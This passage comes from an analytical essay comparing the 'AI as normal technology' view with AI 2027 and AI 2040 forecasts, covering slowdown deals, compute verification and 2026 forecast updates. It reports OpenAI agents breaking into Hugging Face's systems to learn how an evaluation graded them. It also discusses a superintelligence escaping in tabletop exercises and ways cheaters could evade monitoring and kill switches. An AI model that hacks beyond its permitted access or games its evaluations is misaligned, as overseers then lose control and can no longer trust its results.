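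The statement turns on "strong AGI", AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Both also think that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within ten years. They made several dated claims together:

| Date | Shared expectation |
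|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028 | AI may outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 |
| Before 2029 | Strong AGI will probably not arrive |
| Early 2029 | The world will probably look much as it did in 2025; people will still do most jobs, and AI will not discover new science on its own |
| End of 2029 | It would not be very surprising if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website |

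The first and last of these claims are so cautious that hardly any event could refute them. The claim about new science is bolder, but already looked too cautious by late 2026. Both teams made all of these claims, so only their longer-term forecasts can show which team is right. At the time, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave even odds of strong AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, each at least two years later than their estimates when AI 2027 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

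According to the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because an AI would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. AI 2027's team, by contrast, expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI does all the work of AI research.

The two teams agree on more policy questions than one might expect. Both regard alignment as unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They also agree that a secret burst of rapid AI progress inside a company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one. Such monitoring matters for the risk of war because openness about the pace of progress would reduce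 the guessing between rivals that worries Kreps.

### Does AI research skip the slow stages?

Hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can use its own newest model the day it is ready. The company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new factory, and its staff already know how to use the product. In the formula, f may be close to 1 for AI research even if it is small everywhere else. AI could then go through many generations of improvement before the rest of the economy has adjusted to the first.

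There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to using agents that write entire files. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied the effect at Anthropic's request. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as previously took two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have made 1.2 years of progress without that help, so AI made progress about 1.7 times faster. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

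Narayanan replied to this kind of evidence in a September 2026 post about another set of Anthropic's figures. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that even automating the process may not speed up progress. He cites software as a precedent, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off users are. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and can't be specified precisely, so they would remain a bottleneck. He also fears that researchers who all use the same models will have similar ideas, so the field will learn less even though each researcher produces more.

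Narayanan and Kapoor have also worked with colleagues to test AI on open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). Narayanan doesn't rely on this result, since better models might soon overcome the agents' weaknesses. His main reply is that even an AI that could improve itself would face limits in the outside world.

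That reply is convincing for medicine or farming, but less so for uses of AI that need little from the outside world. For example, an AI that is brilliant at breaking into computers can do so whether or not its victims have reorganised their workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### Armies, and leaders who believe in a race

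Armed forces may also adopt AI faster than civilians do, because they can keep their failures secret and may fear losing a war more than they fear accidents. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, describes a 9 January 2026 order for the American military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo refers to "the AI arms race" as an established fact and calls for systems whose parts the military can replace as fast as companies improve them. Slow military procurement and training may delay adoption, but the order shows a push for speed that Narayanan and Kapoor could not find in civilian life in 2025.

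Even if nobody can gain a decisive lead, a government that thinks a rival could gain one may attack to prevent it, as Mueller argued about AGI in general. Such beliefs are easy to find. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) admires the essay but says that if it is wrong, the first country with self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power. He notes that Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60%. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that Americans have misread China's aims for AI, and argues that the story of a race is undermining international cooperation whether or not it is accurate.

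Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, also question how real the race is. They wrote as Presidents Trump and Xi were preparing to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. They note that the White House had started calling the subject "superintelligence", which suggests that it does not see AI as a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered this objection as it applies to war. Their general position partly answers it, because they recommend treating AI as a normal technology as well as predicting that it will be one. They accept that human and political choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in AI 2027. Leaders who treated AI as they treat electricity would have little reason for a preventive attack. But both sides would have to follow that recommendation, and each would have to believe the other had, because a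 government that thinks its rival is racing for dominance won't be reassured by a theory that the rival will fail.

### What the authors changed in 2026

In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) used this and similar incidents to review their predictions. They concluded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before deployment, while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI, which improves unevenly, could advance in a field such as cybersecurity.

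These concessions are significant because the original argument was that risk arises in deployment, where adoption is slow and people have time to react. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out on their own, and that AI may soon shift the balance towards attackers. They also call for defences against the risks of military AI, which they had left out in 2025.

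Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their framework still hold. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear while it was still fairly harmless, and the agents at OpenAI did little serious damage and did a poor job of hiding what they had done. The public quickly became angry. They conclude that money spent on controlling AI from outside will probably achieve more than the same amount spent on alignment.

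In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, and they want resilience to be central to managing the risks. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change, but also plan to measure progress towards self-improving AI so that society gets some warning if it comes.

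Narayanan would regulate closed loops in which AI designs its own successors. In his September 2026 post, he argues that people can keep control of AI as long as they take part at enough points in building it. A closed loop could remove them, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. OpenAI had just said that nobody should pursue such a loop until it can be done safely. A rule against it would bring back a problem that a normal technology was supposed to avoid, because each country would want to know that its rivals were not running the loop in secret.

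## What would a negotiated slowdown look like, and would it hold?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international ban on letting AI rapidly improve itself. In this scenario, the United States and China agree on the ban in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. By then, dozens of companies around the world have caught up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in their 9 July announcement of the scenario that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the deal.

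Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend that governments adopt the plan. They do not predict that governments will adopt it, but they do predict what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats if it would benefit. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody works out in detail what would happen if governments tried them. He writes scenarios to test such plans.

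### Five plans

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president has five options. Kokotajlo explained them in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | What the United States does | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets its companies race, and puts AI in charge of research and weapons to beat China | China may attack or sabotage American AI before it is overpowered |
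| C ("burn the lead") | Regulates AI, but slows it by no more than its lead of a few months | China still has reason to fear American superintelligence |
| B | Burns the lead and also sabotages Chinese AI | China may retaliate, and the sabotage may escalate |
| S ("shut it all down") | Agrees with other countries to stop developing more advanced AI | Low during the ban, but the race may restart when it ends |
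| A | Agrees with China to continue slowly and in the open | Low while the deal holds, but a collapse could start a faster race |

In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance, China finds this unacceptable, and talks fail. The project chose to write in this refusal, just as it chose to have the president reject China's concessions in AI 2027. In Plan A, by contrast, the leading country accepts inspection too.

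The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously as a more cautious alternative to Plan A, but its main worry is that a shutdown would eventually break down. Plan A is meant to use the time better by having increasingly capable AI help with safety research before the deal can fail.

### From the agreement to the pause

The deal begins with two countries but has to expand, because other countries also build AI and make essential parts of the chips. Within a year or two, most major countries have joined what the scenario calls the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does, so there is no single world regulator. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

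First, the two governments find the chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so governments can control new supply by allowing sales only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he says this would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers to get permission before reselling chips.

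Smuggling could make this step much harder. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government might not know where some of China's chips are and so could not prove it was keeping the deal. He would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them.

The chips then move to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop. The first batch would cost several billion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

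In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify some agreements on AI. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons that use AI. Governments could therefore be fairly sure that nobody was training a superintelligence in a known data centre, but still be uncertain how each other's armed forces were using AI.

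Companies must also publish their research, including how they design, train and align frontier models, with logs of new work appearing online in real time. Data centres that serve customers remain private, and model weights stay secret so that terrorists cannot remove the safeguards. Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly inspections because a company could break the rules between visits or mislead the few officials who came. Publication also lets companies in other countries catch up.

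From the early 2030s, the United States and China together raise a shared ceiling on how capable models can be, and companies build up to it. Most progress comes from more compute. Companies have less reason to invest in new algorithms if competitors can copy them immediately, and regulators can ban algorithms they consider too dangerous.

In the scenario, governments almost completely stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities in about 2035, when AI can match top human experts at nearly all tasks. Companies keep this AI in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Huge numbers of copies work on alignment, and the pause can continue until alignment is solved. It ends in 2040, when governments trust AI enough to give it the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, notes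 that the scenario's authors seem careful not to call this handover wise.

Life changes very quickly even during the slowdown. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by AI. The economy can double every year, which creates another possible cause of war. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as large after ten years, and the United States could easily crush China.

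In Fearon's model, this gap need not cause war by itself. If each country's chance of winning a war equaled its share of their combined output, America's chance would rise from 50% to about 56% in the first year, and the United States could still compensate China if they bargained every year. But the governments would have to keep renegotiating for a decade while their economies changed radically. Plan A instead limits growth to one doubling a year, through tradable limits on compute, and confines the fastest-growing industries to zones that other countries can monitor.

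### Mutually assured compute destruction

By the time a deal broke down, the world would have much more compute than when the deal began. Someone who was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. If the deal collapsed, both sides would then return to roughly the compute they had before it.

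Kokotajlo describes two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's AI chips, and would use both. American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips could depend on codes from the United States. In case somebody found a way round the codes, each country could also build its new data centres near its rival. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first to stop the enemy from using them. Losing the data centres this way would do great economic damage but kill far fewer people than missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

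Canadians might not want Chinese data centres in their country, especially ones designed for easy capture. Kokotajlo replies that the two powers could pick other hosts. A country with no AI industry might welcome the money, a share in the data centres and some influence over how AI develops.

The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks complained on LessWrong that the scenario had not cited his earlier proposal, and the AI Futures Project apologised and promised to add a reference. Under Plan A, however, rivals agree beforehand on what each may destroy and move those targets away from cities, which should make an attack less likely to escalate. But governments still have to decide what justifies an attack, and a government that used a pretext to destroy the data centres would also destroy much of its own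 economy.

### Would China and the United States sign?

Kokotajlo sees two reasons why Chinese leaders might agree. They might come to fear losing control of AI, perhaps after more incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They might also conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep China behind, and that even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence would be too dangerous. An enforced tie would then suit them. But he thinks they probably don't hold either view yet. As long as they expect to win in the long run, they have little reason to sign.

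One reader of *AI 2040* objected that a deal could be good for China but bad for Xi Jinping and his inner circle, because it might reduce their power at home. Another replied that losing the race would be more dangerous for them, since they might be overthrown or killed.

Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. Under Plan A, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but gets a guarantee that it will keep more compute than China. He thinks Americans should also want to prevent a third world war, and to stop a president or the head of a company from using superintelligence to become a dictator.

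In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any single set of terms would satisfy both the United States and China. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but Washington would find these concessions hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would regard it as containment. Verification does not solve this problem, because it only helps states keep a bargain that both already prefer to racing.

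A simple version of the bargaining model shows when such a bargain exists. Suppose American leaders think they have a 90% chance of winning the race, Chinese leaders think they have a 30% chance, and both see a chance r that misaligned AI will take everything from both of them. Racing is then worth 0.9(1 − r) of the stake to the United States and 0.3(1 − r) to China. A deal can satisfy both only if these add up to no more than 1:

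1.2(1 − r) ≤ 1, so r must be at least about 17%.

If both put the risk at 2%, they demand 118% of the stake between them, so no deal is possible. At 30%, they demand 84%, so both can gain from a deal. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest if leaders are confident of winning and not very afraid of AI. Kokotajlo expects both attitudes to change as AI improves.

His evidence comes partly from tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project had run about 100 by July 2026, and in many of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI together. They usually did so too late, after a superintelligence had escaped. The exercises suggest that leaders might accept a drastic deal if they were frightened enough, but not that they would do so in time.

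### Why the delay cannot last

Plan A tries to solve alignment within about a decade because its authors doubt that governments could hold AI back for much longer. Alexander gives three reasons:

- Treaties decay. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
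- Governments may hide compute. If they fail to find 1.5% of the chips, a secret project could use these to keep working towards superintelligence.
- Training gets cheaper. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model that needs a vast data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors could not watch them all.

He adds his own reason, that delaying AI also delays its help with other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

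The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes the final acceleration to superintelligence about five times as fast. In the scenario, the world has compute equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and companies use about half of it for research. A government that hid 1.5% of the total would have the equivalent of 3 million chips, about one thirty-third of what the open projects use for research. If the same rule applies to smaller projects, an acceleration that would take one year in the open would take about 12 years in secret.

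The secret Chinese project in the AI Futures Project's own example is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The rule alone would give a later date because the project has so much less compute, but it can copy the research that everyone else has to publish. The AI Futures Project considers it very likely that governments would discover a project of this size, and expects better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, to rule out such a project by 2040.

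A secret project would be more dangerous if somebody invented a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that such breakthroughs have been rare, and that Plan A has no obvious reason to make them more common. Kokotajlo also argues that people who fear small projects should fear the current race even more, because if a project with hardly any compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do so in a few months.

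### A faster race if the deal collapses

Davidson accepts the need for a slowdown but warns that, under this plan, companies would keep building data centres while the deal held. If it collapsed, they could use those data centres to race much faster than they could have without a deal.

According to Forethought, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 in Plan A and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes the acceleration five times as fast, an acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). A company that broke the rules could also use every algorithm that regulators had banned, since the research would already be public.

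More countries and companies would be able to do this as they caught up with the leaders. If each government feared that another could gain a decisive strategic advantage within a week, each would be tempted to start racing first. Fearon's model predicts this instability when moving first gives a large advantage.

How much the tinder matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Davidson points out that if that race would almost certainly have ended in extinction, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have kept takeoff slow and the risk of extinction at 10%, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

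Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to remove the tinder before anyone can use it. Davidson doubts that it would work reliably.

Governments might notice a violation too late, since a few days' delay could give the cheater time to finish. Even if they noticed in time, the cheater might already have copied its weights and algorithms elsewhere. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring system. Kokotajlo expects public logs to reveal a dangerous project about as quickly as anything could, because rival companies and governments would all be reading them. But a cheater would try to falsify the logs, so their value depends on the monitoring equipment that checks them.

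Destroying the data centres could also take too long. A country that cheats might have disabled the kill switches or have troops ready to fly in and defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its data centres abroad. The arrangement gets harder with three leading powers. If Europe caught up and placed some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not destroy them all. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might side with Europe.

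Davidson worries most that governments would decide not to punish a violation. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps states from attacking, but here it would discourage the punishment that the deal relies on. If China destroyed American data centres over a violation, it would expect to lose its own.

Acting would also harm China more as time passes. Suppose China thinks that letting the United States continue has a probability q of leading to disaster, and that destroying both countries' compute would do China a fraction k of the harm the disaster would. China should act only if q is greater than k. If k is 5% early in the deal, a risk just above 5% is enough to justify acting. If k has risen to 40% by the late 2030s, the United States could take a risk of nearly 40% before China had a good reason to stop it.

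China would have another reason to hesitate. By 2040 in Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Of the stored chips that would survive a collapse, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. If China enforced the deal, its compute would fall from more than half of the US total to a tenth of it.

Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because factories and robots could soon rebuild them. Davidson thinks governments would have to destroy those too, which by then would mean most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

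Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but considers this useful, because it would stop governments from destroying data centres over a tariff while still letting them act if something frightened them more than the economic damage. If they chose not to act, they would presumably consider the danger fairly small. Even then, he thinks the world would have benefited from several years of slower, more open research.

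This reply assumes that governments would judge the danger correctly within a few days. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI could decide instead, destroying the data centres without waiting for human approval if it detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies.

If the deal collapses and nobody destroys the data centres, China will be closer to the United States in compute than it is today, and will have the same algorithms. Davidson fears that China might then win the race and that its leader could become a global dictator. Still, he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of this outcome.

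### Should governments cap compute instead?

Davidson would start with the opposite of Plan A, having governments ban new data centres and chip factories but allow slow improvements in software. If the deal then broke down, there would be much less unused capacity to race with.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but gives several reasons for preferring more compute. Governments can destroy chips, but they cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to make safety methods fail. Extra compute could also let companies use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could use AI that reasons in readable text even if it needed ten times as much compute as AI that does not.

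Davidson agrees that adding compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable. But he argues that researchers will eventually have to learn to align less readable AI, and could use the AI they already have to help. He adds that governments could improve software first and add compute later if they needed it. If they added compute first and then found they couldn't enforce the deal, they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. This is a strong argument for starting with a cap, since nobody yet knows how well compute destruction would work. One weakness of a cap is that better software could leak to hidden projects.

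One reader who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project on LessWrong wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines in those factories. If the deal later failed, companies might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, giving governments time to negotiate a new deal.

The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden projects more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while other companies had hundreds of millions of them. If nobody else had any, the same project could slowly improve its algorithms until it was only a few years from automating AI research.

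The reader was less worried, because a secret superintelligence would still have to build robots and weapons, and other countries would probably notice, whereas under Plan A it could take over existing robots and data centres. The secret project's chips would also wear out, probably within about five years, and it would struggle to replace them. Both sides could be right, since dismantling the chip industry seems safer for the first decade or so but becomes riskier later if governments never agree on how to restart AI development safely.

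### Publishing research cannot be undone

Plan A is supposed to be reversible, but governments could not take back research that companies had already published. Kokotajlo's argument that nobody can uninvent an algorithm also applies to his own plan. If the plan collapsed, compute might return to its 2029 level, but every country would still know how to build the AI of the 2030s. One reader concluded that uncertainty about publication was a reason to prefer a policy that governments could change later.

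Published methods could also help people outside the deal. Another reader feared that such people might use the methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous, even if companies kept their new models' weights secret. The greatest danger would come from an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence no longer needed a large data centre. A third reader therefore wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, as the United States has long restricted knowledge about military radar. Chinese and American researchers with security clearances would work in each other's laboratories, but the public would not see their results.

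The AI Futures Project is open to stricter controls but thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant in the discussion noted that both governments would know about any very efficient algorithm their researchers discovered. Each could run it in secret, and neither could check whether the other was doing so. Secrecy would therefore keep the algorithm from terrorists but would not protect the deal.

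The AI Futures Project also expects publication to slow research, because companies will invest less in discoveries that competitors can copy. Several readers doubted this, since a company might still profit from being first and the chance to publish could attract good researchers. According to one of them, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulators rather than transparency.

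If so, publication is useful mainly because it lets people see what companies are doing. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, argues that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Stopping would require somebody with enough authority to make the companies comply.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Inspectors can report what a data centre is doing, but officials still have to decide whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor compute but has no real procedures for making decisions.

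In Kokotajlo's example of a dispute, a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns continuously on the job. This could make the AI much more capable and defeat existing alignment methods. The Chinese regulator thinks the work is safe, but the American government does not. The United States protests and perhaps threatens tariffs. It would destroy the company's compute only if it were extremely frightened, so the company probably continues. Under this system, the most alarming projects would not go ahead, but many moderately alarming ones would.

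A reader on LessWrong imagined how a slowdown agreement could fail gradually. An Indian company publishes a method that seems to make its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the method has also made the AI more capable and write to the American AI safety agency, which has only 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and an offshore data centre's effect on fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that AI has become more inclined to scheme. The president, who is also dealing with a war in the Middle East, would have to confront several countries over a slight rise in a technical score.

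All the monitoring equipment works in this scenario. One reader concluded that regulators could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and that companies willing to bend the rules would get ahead. Chips and factories are physical objects, so governments could control them more easily.

Kokotajlo says his greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks publication would help, because a company's rivals would have the information and the motive to argue against approval. Slower progress would also give officials time to learn. But in the Indian example, the rivals copy the method instead of opposing it, because each can benefit immediately and the danger is uncertain. Kokotajlo says people who are very afraid of such mistakes should choose Plan S.

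### The odds, and an earlier first step

The AI Futures Project does not expect most of this to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of adoption. Even if the plan were adopted, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

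Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over a long slowdown. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of collapsing within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan includes compute destruction because its authors take this possibility seriously, so it matters a lot whether Davidson is right to doubt that destroying compute would work.

The deal might also come too late. When he gave the interview, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the governments in the scenario do not reach agreement until 2029. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might influence AI policy more than rivalry with China would, and Kokotajlo largely agreed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same.

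As a tentative first step, he suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25–50%. Officials could enforce the rule without knowing the details of each experiment. China might catch up a little, but he expects its progress to slow too, because Chinese companies get many of their ideas from American ones.

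## Which assumptions fit AI progress up to late 2026?

By late 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up AI research somewhat earlier than AI 2027 had predicted, which counts against the scenarios with slower progress. But the leading American companies were closer together than in AI 2027, and AI had changed ordinary work much less than it had changed AI research. The American government was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

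### How AI 2027's first predictions turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each measure had moved with the predicted pace and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this figure to about 75%.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
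|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes with 80% reliability | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
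| How much AI speeds up AI software research | — | Behind the predicted pace |

The task-length forecast has two versions because the graph that the team originally published contained an error. The lower score is for that graph.

The overall score is 58–66% when the predictions are grouped by category, but taken individually they have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the grouped figure more reliable. They graded their own predictions, but published them with the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

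At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a later takeoff, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought companies could not keep increasing their training compute and staff so quickly.

### Forecasts that kept moving earlier

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts about every quarter. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, which resembles AI 2027's superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

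| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the change in April came from new measurements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that judgement alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

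In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this speed-up "uplift" and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

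The result is very sensitive to the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. If the uplift started at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest possible value, the automated coder would not arrive until spring 2030.

### METR's estimate and the November update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data on Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and on its compute and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The main published evidence for the speedup is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

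METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice the old pace, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times faster. Multiplying the effects of the causes instead of adding them gives almost the same answer, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

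*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of AI 2027. This is compatible with the July grade of 75%, because the grade averages many measures and this lead is on only one. It is still a reversal from February, when AI's contribution to research was one of the measures that were behind.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of all AI progress also requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explained why using a case in which AI doubles the rate of progress. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute normally contribute half of progress each. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if it matters as much as labour,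 algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much labour.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guessed that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. This guess allowed for uncertainty and for easy discoveries running out sooner. In informal polls, the staff said 12 times.

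On 10 November, five days after METR's study came out, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given even odds of one before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. They used several methods:

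| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep accelerating progress | During 2027 |
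| Keep only the runs of the team's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

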